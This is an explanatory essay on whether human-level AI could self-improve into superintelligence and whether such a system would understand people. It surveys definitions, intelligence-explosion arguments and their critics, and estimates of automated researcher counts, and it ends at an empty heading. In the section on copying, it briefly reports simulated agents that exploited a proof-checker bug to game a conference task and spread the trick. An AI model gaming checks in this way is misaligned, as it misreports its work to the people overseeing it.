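# From human-level AI to superintelligence: self-improvement, and whether a superintelligence would fully understand humans

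## What human-level AI and superintelligence mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a nearer milestone, a system about as capable as a typical person at most of those tasks. One question is whether an AI system that does research as well as people do could lead to superintelligence by improving AI systems, including itself. Another is whether a superintelligence would understand human minds and societies completely, or only better than people do.

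Whether a superintelligence would understand humans depends partly on how it improves itself, because self-improvement may be uneven. A person or machine doing AI research can change a training method, run the experiment and see whether the change helped. Someone who tries to work out why a marriage failed or a government fell may never learn whether the explanation was right. So a system may become good at understanding people at the same time as it becomes good at research, or much later.

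### Human-level AI

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, defines it as AI that matches median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The median person can't do AI research, so a system could meet this definition and still contribute nothing to the design of its successor. For self-improvement, the relevant threshold is human-level performance *at AI research*, meaning about as good as professional AI researchers. Existing systems already beat most people at many tasks, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman at many things.

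*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with humans on ten cognitive faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the eight. Testers would give an AI system private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and record the share of people the system beats. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone. Because problem solving and social cognition are scored separately, the results would show whether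 a system is brilliant at one but poor at the other.

### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, scientific creativity and general wisdom. He left open whether such an intellect would be conscious. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it more broadly, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Sotala, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*).

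This definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would fully understand humans. Human behaviour is surely a domain of interest, but a system could know far more about people than they know about one another and still know only a small part of what there is to know. "Virtually all" also leaves room for exceptions.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together, as EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* paraphrases him, vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter. The usual comparison for this form is the gap between humans and other animals, which don't acquire human cognitive abilities however hard people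 train them.

The three forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who runs at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Collective intelligence is more useful when a task can be split into parts. Bostrom also claims that the differences matter less in the long run, because any of the three forms could eventually build the others. This claim rests on an assumption about self-improvement, that minds which are only faster or only more numerous could make the discoveries needed to build a quality superintelligence. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the definitions.

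### The DeepMind threshold

In 1998 Bostrom argued that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, partly because they are not intellects (nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). Genewein and colleagues use large organisations as the benchmark. They define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that takes perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For 20,000 experts, that means doing 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

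The definition limits humans to the tools of 2010 because people can do more with better tools, and the standard for "better than humans" would otherwise rise as tools improve. In the extreme case, humans could match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition on which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans no longer improves its performance. They set it aside, partly because it could wrongly suggest that humans have become obsolete, when it would still take humans to get outputs that humans find worthwhile.

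A system that matched but did not surpass experts across a broad range of tasks would fall between human-level AI and this threshold. Genewein and colleagues concede that it would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence. Two people who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive may therefore just be thinking of different systems.

The threshold is also much harder to clear on some problems than on others. Sotala reproduces a 1992 comparison by Shanteau, which lists weather forecasters, physicists and chess masters among the professions where experience produces real expertise, and clinical psychologists, parole officers, court judges and stock brokers among those where it doesn't. Shanteau attributes the difference to feedback, which forecasters get quickly and repeatedly on the same task. Many of the professions in the second group involve judging other people. If ten thousand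 experts on human behaviour don't do much better than one, outperforming all of them is not strong evidence of understanding humans.

### A scale with a top

*Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) offers a mathematical way to ask whether intelligence can extend far beyond the human level. It scores an agent by the rewards it earns, averaged over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more: Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ). The agent is π, the sum runs over every computable environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment and the machine can't do anything useful in the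 others. A theoretical agent named AIXI gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable world as a hypothesis, favours simple ones, updates on what it observes and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general, so real programs can only approximate AIXI and will score lower.

On at least one serious definition, intelligence forms a continuum, and nothing in the mathematics makes the human level a ceiling. This doesn't establish what machines we can actually build. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computation for linear gains in intelligence. It is also unclear from the theory where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter wrote that it was hard to know how well a human would do in complex environments, and wondered whether the human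 score might be "not that high" compared with that of some learning algorithms.

The scale itself is also a problem, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly the reference machine that runs the programs. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) built a weighting that gives high probability to a world in which any departure from some chosen behaviour brings zero reward forever after. An agent that plans with this weighting sticks to the chosen behaviour, however bad it is, unless the agent already expects very little reward. Changing the reference machine in such ways can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and the score of any computable agent arbitrarily close to the maximum. No one has yet produced an agreed criterion for a natural reference machine that would rule out such machines.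 *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that the scheme uses to justify favouring simple worlds.

As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, the weighting means that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A description of a human society presumably takes far more than 100 bits, so an agent's skill with people would barely affect its score. Genewein and colleagues don't use the score literally, which seems wise.

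### Uneven ability

Researchers call the abilities of real AI systems "jagged" because they are far above human experts at some tasks and below an ordinary person at others, so they don't fit on a single scale. The 2026 achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can blow up in finite time, and the translation of Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also name continual learning (picking up new skills after training ends), very long inputs and robust planning as clear weaknesses of current models.

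An AI system will surpass the typical person at different abilities in different years, so "human-level" describes a range of capability rather than a single point. By the time the system surpasses the typical person at the last ability, it may be far better than every human at the first, so part of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence can close before human-level AI exists.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the strengths of several AI systems across eight groups of abilities. Social cognition was among the strongest, along with language and general knowledge, while action planning and instrumental reasoning were among the weakest. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that understanding people must come last. Burnell and colleagues count social cognition among the areas where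 existing tests have large gaps, so a system could score highly without understanding people well.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the jagged profile to the training data. Some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Records of behaviour therefore contain little information about them, and systems trained on those records are unreliable in exactly those areas. If this is right, more of the same data won't even out the profile, and a self-improving system would need a new kind of data about people as well as better algorithms.

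### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. No single program has to rewrite itself. Beyond that, people use the term loosely. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 whose members realised they had to be clearer about what they meant by it. One question is whether it counts if humans still do some of the steps and AI speeds up the rest, which Conitzer remarks already seems true. Another is whether it counts if AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve the plans.

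In a small experiment, Conitzer also asked an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train a language model from scratch. The system did so from a single general instruction, then worked on improving the model when asked. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it. Although an AI had built another AI, this was not recursive self-improvement, which requires a successor that is better than its maker at building successors.

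Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish ordinary from recursive improvement in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. They write each round of improvement as X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)], where X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. In ordinary improvement, X might be a model or its tools, and the improver does not change. Improvement becomes recursive when the improver also improves.

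Nearly every argument about how fast AI could improve uses two quantities, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. The computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, according to figures cited by Genewein and colleagues. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. Algorithmic efficiency gets most of the attention because researchers, human or artificial, can raise it without new chips.

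Ability does not grow in proportion to effective compute, though. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth in effective compute every year adds one step a year.

### Three claims that people run together

People discussing self-improvement often conflate three claims, none of which implies the next: that AI speeds up AI research, that the speed-up compounds, and that the result is superintelligence.

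The claim that AI speeds up AI research is the easiest to support. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that some version of the self-improvement loop already operates, citing the speed-ups that AI companies report from using AI internally, but adds that researchers have no agreed measure of how much of their work AI has automated. A speed-up alone is not an intelligence explosion. If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then stayed at that level, research would continue at double its earlier pace without accelerating further.

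For the speed-up to compound, each gain must bring the next one sooner. Tadepalli considers a loop self-sustaining if AI progress would accelerate even with no growth in computing hardware or in the number of human researchers. The result would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The phrase comes from a 1965 essay by the mathematician I. J. Good. Liu and colleagues warn against inferring a self-sustaining loop from a series of better models, because a fixed improvement method can produce better systems round after round without the method itself getting any better at improving them.

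Self-improvement can speed up AI progress and still stop short of superintelligence. Conitzer thinks the process might fizzle out, leaving AI that is somewhat better but not different in kind, or might take off and leave people unable to follow at all how the machine conceives of the world. Conitzer doubts that many people have thought hard about which to expect. Superintelligence could also arrive without self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes: more scale, new kinds of algorithm, and large collectives of AI agents.

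A self-improvement loop driven by measurable gains in AI research could produce a system that is the best AI researcher in existence but understands people little better than it did at the start. That system would not be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition or DeepMind's.

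## The argument that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence

The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few sentences of the essay that made it famous. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Laid out in steps, with an unstated one filled in, the reasoning is:

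1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so an intelligence explosion would follow.

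Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, since "every intellectual activity" includes machine design by definition. Step 3 is less secure, because a better designer might reach the same designs faster or with fewer resources without ever finding a superior one. Even if each machine can improve on its maker, the argument doesn't establish how large the improvements would be, so they could shrink towards zero.

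Good also started from a machine already far more intelligent than people, and he only estimated what it would take to get there from human level. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably get ultraintelligence "at double the cost". He gave no reason for the figure. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, doubling the computation raises ability by less than a third of a step.

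### A version in three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument a more careful form. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. People will build AI before long.
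2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or unwillingness. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines might not want to continue or might actively prevent others from continuing.

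In support of premise 1, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should produce it faster. In a 2012 reply to critics, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. One worry was that intelligence may have evolved here through extraordinary luck. Our existence doesn't rule this out, because only places that had such luck contain anyone to notice. AI systems now outperform most people at many tasks, so the dispute has largely moved to premises 2 and 3.

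Whether Premise 2 holds depends on how people build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because past a certain point a more accurate emulation is no cleverer than the brain it copies. Machine learning looks extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. People also use it to build today's leading systems, so the premise has better support now than it had in 2010. When the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit, Chalmers answered that getting from AI to AI+ takes only a small extension.

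Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its maker, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If the thesis holds, AI₁ can build an AI₂ that is better than itself by at least δ, AI₂ can build AI₃, and so on until the steps add up to AI++. If δ is instead treated as a ratio, with each generation 10% more capable than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the gains halve each time (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

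The thesis only has to hold for one family of systems, and only for the number of generations it takes to reach AI++.

### Is designing AI a single skill?

In these arguments, "intelligence" means both what makes a machine a good designer and the thing whose growth people care about. Chalmers shows how to avoid the word by treating the two separately. Let G be a capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. Programming ability might be one. Let H be any capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science. If G explodes, H also explodes only if the two are linked. The link can be loose, as long as a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

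Chalmers concedes that the strength of the links is an open question. He finds it easier to believe in an explosion of scientific ability than in one of happiness, and suspects that wisdom might not keep up with intelligence either. Understanding people might lag too. His fallback argument is that a superb designer needn't have a capacity itself if it can build other systems that do. This works well enough when the designer can test for the capacity, but less well when testing is hard, as with explaining why governments fall.

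A human-level system might not have G, since the average person can't do AI research. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the most poorly developed parts of the field. Instead, AI systems became strong programmers early, as the translation of Bun shows, so they gained a skill that is very useful for self-improvement before many others. But AI research also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running.

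### From an equal to a superior

Hall pointed out that a human-level system could do AI research and build a system as good as itself without starting an intelligence explosion. If people can build their equal, that equal can build its own equal, and this can continue forever without any gain in ability. An explosion also requires what Hall calls universality, a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and people may not have reached that level.

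No known animal improves itself without limit. Chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI, and people reach a fairly stable understanding of the world as they grow up and don't improve themselves exponentially after that. Early programs that showed some promise of open-ended learning, notably Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, stopped making progress, and many AI researchers came to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Another worry is theoretical. A system that learns quickly has to start with strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions restrict what it can learn.

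On the other side, evolution also works by search, and if search always stalls, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall also compares people with Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% bigger than ours but whose technology barely changed in 100,000 years. He thinks this suggests that modern humans crossed some mental threshold. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises an objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked why the human level should be special. Such a threshold, if it exists, would be one answer.

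Hall found science the most compelling case. Poor memory, old age and death limit any individual, but the scientific community doesn't seem to have an upper bound on what it can learn. If engineers can build one human-level machine, they can build a machine that emulates a whole community of scientists. Hall concluded that the community is universal and that the average individual may fall just short. He noted that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers.

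A sceptic would answer that universality can't be established this way because science may not have reached its limit yet, and that seems right. Learning more about the world is also a different ability from building minds that are better at learning. Scientists have done the first for centuries with much the same brains. The argument still supports a practical point, which is that a single system of average ability probably wouldn't set off an explosion, but a large community of systems at the level of research scientists might. Hall expected any takeoff to be slower for this reason.

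### Intelligence outside the brain

If people owe their abilities largely to the community around them, improving a single mind may not achieve much. The AI researcher François Chollet made this objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence. A brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and the environment is currently the bottleneck. He places most human intelligence in our civilisation rather than in our heads. In a passage reproduced by Mind Matters (2018), he also argues that the brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes that follow objects, and needs these expectations to take control of the body at all. Mind Matters reports that he expected intelligence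 to keep growing with civilisation, but at a linear pace.

Chalmers had already answered earlier versions of the objection in 2012. He argued that if bodies and cultures are crucial to intelligence, engineers can supply them by giving an AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or by simulating an environment along with the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower. Yudkowsky thought this was a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human, and added that the civilisation of 2017 would look like magic to someone from 1517.

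These two comparisons support different conclusions, because humans and chimpanzees have different brains, while the people of 1517 and 2017 had the same kind of brain. Nearly all of the difference between 1517 and 2017 comes from what civilisation accumulated over those 500 years, which is Chollet's point. His objection seems strong against a program that rewrites itself in isolation, but it is weaker against AI systems that learn from what people have written, use people's tools and add their own results to that shared knowledge. Those systems would be improving civilisation's knowledge and tools as well as their own intelligence, and the pace would depend on how quickly they could run experiments and get new hardware.

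### Does each gain bring another?

Chalmers has little evidence for the proportionality thesis itself. He mentions that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that one case can't show that gains would persist over many generations, especially one from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing intelligent systems. And it's not obvious that Turing's advantage as a designer was small, or that the machines he designed could design anything.

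A teacher in an audience at Berkeley raised a different problem with Chalmers. Suppose we taught someone to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so this "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has a flaw, and Chalmers suggests that it may be the assumption of proportionality. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the brain limits what any teacher can do. A defender of the original argument has to explain why designing AI is different. One difference is that AI researchers can change almost anything about a system, whereas teachers can't redesign their pupils' brains. That removes a limit on improvement, but it doesn't show that the gains are proportionate.

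Thorstad's wider case is about the burden of proof. He grants human-level AI for the sake of argument but disputes the claim that intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. Even exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and if intelligence doubles every two years, it still takes 20. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

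Accelerating growth tends to stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that a claim of sustained acceleration starts out improbable and needs very strong evidence. He then gives reasons to expect a slowdown: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, energy and the laws of physics set limits, and large increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance.

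None of this rules out an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad doesn't claim that it does. The growing difficulty of finding ideas slows progress only if it rises faster than research effort, which also rises in a self-improvement loop. He objects that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't shown that effort would rise faster than the difficulty.

### What the replies answer

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, defend the hypothesis in two ways. They first distinguish a weak version from a strong one and argue that the weak version has better arguments behind it, faces less compelling objections and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. This may well be true, but it doesn't refute Thorstad's case against sustained, accelerating growth, since someone could accept both that case and the weak version.

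Their other defence does address his argument on its own terms. It presents evidence that strong growth in machine learning is plausible, and a mathematical model of the conditions under which to expect it. The data don't settle whether those conditions hold. One crucial quantity is r, the returns to research effort. If research is fully automated and hardware is fixed, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. A reader of the draft noticed a misplaced decimal point in one interval for r, and Kirk-Giannini agreed. The corrected interval, 0.82 to 2.42, is consistent with either outcome.

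A critic questioned the assumption that AI research effort grows in proportion to effective compute, because human researchers each bring their own ideas, training and background, while copies of an AI are all the same. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies could retrain and come up with new ideas of their own, and that a company that keeps hiring gets weaker people on average as it works through the talent pool. The critic accepted that a few copies would add output roughly in proportion to their number, but expected diminishing returns after that because every copy would have the same blind spots.

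Other writers also separate the question of whether AI will become superintelligent from how quickly it will happen. Yampolskiy (2017) points out in *The Singularity May Be Near* that Walsh never denied that AI would surpass people and doubted only that it would lead to runaway growth. According to the abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but it is credible that self-improvement could change AI systems in ways that matter for safety within a short time.

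How much diminishing returns matter depends heavily on how far away superintelligence is. Thorstad allows that they may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An AI++ as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a mouse is presumably much further off than that. DeepMind's threshold, a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, might be much closer, but no one has a scale for measuring either distance.

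### How much room there is above people

Few writers on either side believe that people are already close to the highest possible intelligence. If that were true, self-improvement would soon end. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper bound. He reports that even McDermott, who was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, thought it would be surprising if the least intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the most that is possible.

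The brain also works under constraints that machines don't share. It has to grow from a genome, run on food and fit through the birth canal, and people can hold only a handful of items in working memory at a time. Good expected computers to eventually send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does. He also estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which a 1960s machine could already store. Brain size is weaker evidence that intelligence could go far beyond ours. Good cites an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and he wondered whether some whales might be ultraintelligent. Neanderthals had bigger brains than we do but still went extinct.

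Better hardware doesn't always bring much better results, though, because some problems get exponentially harder. A typical chess position allows about thirty moves, so a program that examines every possibility needs thirty times as much work to look one move further ahead. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only about two moves further. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey in which Thompson and colleagues looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

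However, whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point advantage multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asks only for a measure that fits our ordinary idea of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to be interesting.

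The room to improve on human performance also varies from task to task. Noughts and crosses has none, since an attentive child can play it perfectly, while chess turned out to have a great deal. We can't tell from neuron counts or signal speeds where AI research or understanding other people falls between the two.

### Definitions and measurements

Some of the argument is conceptual. Machine design is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities surpasses them at machine design. Mathematically, enough gains of a fixed ratio will reach any multiple of human ability. Hall's distinction is also conceptual, since the ability to build an equal doesn't entail the ability to build a superior.

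The rest depends on facts about AI systems. Researchers will find out whether machine learning can produce AI that surpasses the best human researchers by trying to build it. To learn whether skill at AI research comes with other abilities, including an understanding of people, they would have to test several generations of systems for both. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it. Testing the thesis means measuring how much each generation of AI contributes to making the next, and whether that contribution grows or shrinks.

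## Speed, copying and coordination

A group of AI systems could become superhuman even if none of its members is smarter than a person. Universities and companies already do things that no individual could do, and AI systems have advantages over people in working quickly and in large numbers. Genewein and colleagues list six such advantages, all of which grow with computing power.

### The advantages of being digital

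A language model can take in several books in seconds, so it could read most of the relevant material before starting work on a problem. More computing power can also speed up its thinking, either by completing each step faster, which helps with almost any problem, or by following many lines of thought at once, which helps only if there are separate parts or alternatives to explore. An AI system's working memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's systems have memorised large parts of the internet.

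Exact copying probably matters most. Raising and educating a scientist takes more than twenty years, and much of what scientists know dies with them. A developer can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, so training one expert is enough to staff a laboratory. The developer can also pause a copy, restore it from a backup or start more copies when there is more work.

Copies can also pool what they learn. People have to put their knowledge into words for others to study, but AI systems can store and replay each other's experience, and copies of one neural network can average the adjustments each makes in training, so that every copy learns from what all of them did. But a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them, for instance because it leaves out what the decision-maker knew. Bad habits can spread too. Genewein and colleagues describe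 a simulated mathematics conference where one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

The sixth advantage is that an AI system doesn't depend on any one machine. It can move to newer hardware, perhaps while still running, or spread itself across several computers.

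Fast communication may also limit how well such systems understand people. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence that humans form rich models of the world and of one another because they communicate so slowly compared with how much they think. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may not need such models, and so may never learn to form them. Training on human data seems to give AI systems some grasp of human concepts, but it's unclear whether that is enough.

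### How many researchers would there be?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers. The calculation uses tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models working on a set of AI research tasks produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

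This assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems, though they may well cost more. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models this way, leaving none for customers.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, 2025) puts the number at 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from how to convert tokens into human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, and at that rate OpenAI's output matched the thinking of 80 million people. A estimate based on how many tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length gave between 2.4 and 24 million. A cruder method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the brain's, gives only about 100,000, which is still some ten times the number of people who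 worked at all the leading AI companies combined.

The number would then grow with effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues estimate increases roughly tenfold a year (1.5 for computation per dollar × 2.5 for spending × 3 for algorithmic efficiency). At that rate, 20 million researchers become 200 million after one year and 20 billion after three, more than twice the world's population. Alternatively, the developer could keep 20 million and try to run each ten times as fast after a year. Both options produce the same number of tokens, but extra chips let a developer run more copies straight away, whereas speeding up a single chain of thought may take faster chips or a model that needs less computation per step.

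Errors in the three factors multiply, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold. Spending may also be growing faster than they assume, at least at the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year while the other two trends continued.

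| Assumption | Growth per year | Researchers after three years, starting from 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stays flat (1.5 × 3) | 4.5 | 1.8 billion |
| DeepMind's estimate, rounded down | 10 | 20 billion |
| Spending grows fourfold (1.5 × 4 × 3) | 18 | 117 billion |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold (1.5 × 2.5 × 6) | 22.5 | 228 billion |

Prices are a partial check on DeepMind's figures for hardware and algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. That is faster than DeepMind's figures alone would suggest, but competition between companies also pushes prices down.

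These numbers are all for copies of one fixed system. A developer that uses its new computing power to train bigger models, run experiments or serve customers will have fewer researchers than the table shows.

DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence amounts to about 200,000 person-years of expert work on one problem. If only the quantity of labour mattered, 20 million researchers could do that much work in under four days.

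### Why a million copies aren't a million researchers

Research is harder to speed up by adding workers than manufacturing is. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory with twice the workers, machines and materials can always make twice as much, but if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of the discovery is worth almost nothing. Economic models usually account for duplicated effort with a term for diminishing returns, λ, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times.

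Some steps in a project can't start until the previous one is finished. If such steps make up a tenth of the work, a million copies can finish the project at most ten times as fast as one copy. Faster thinking shortens the thinking involved in these steps, but not the wait for a training run to end.

Coordination takes effort too. Fifteen agents form 105 pairs that might need to talk, and a million form about 500 billion. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, proposes a "surgical team" with structured communication to reduce this effort. Human organisations use hierarchies for the same reason. AI organisations may need fewer layers, because an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee.

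Kirk-Giannini's critic worried that copies would share blind spots. Trammell likewise remarks that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, the copies would have much the same biases. He thinks quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. But neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, so he expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. He also thinks that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. That number would still have a limit, and raising it is itself a research problem.

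### Experiments with more agents

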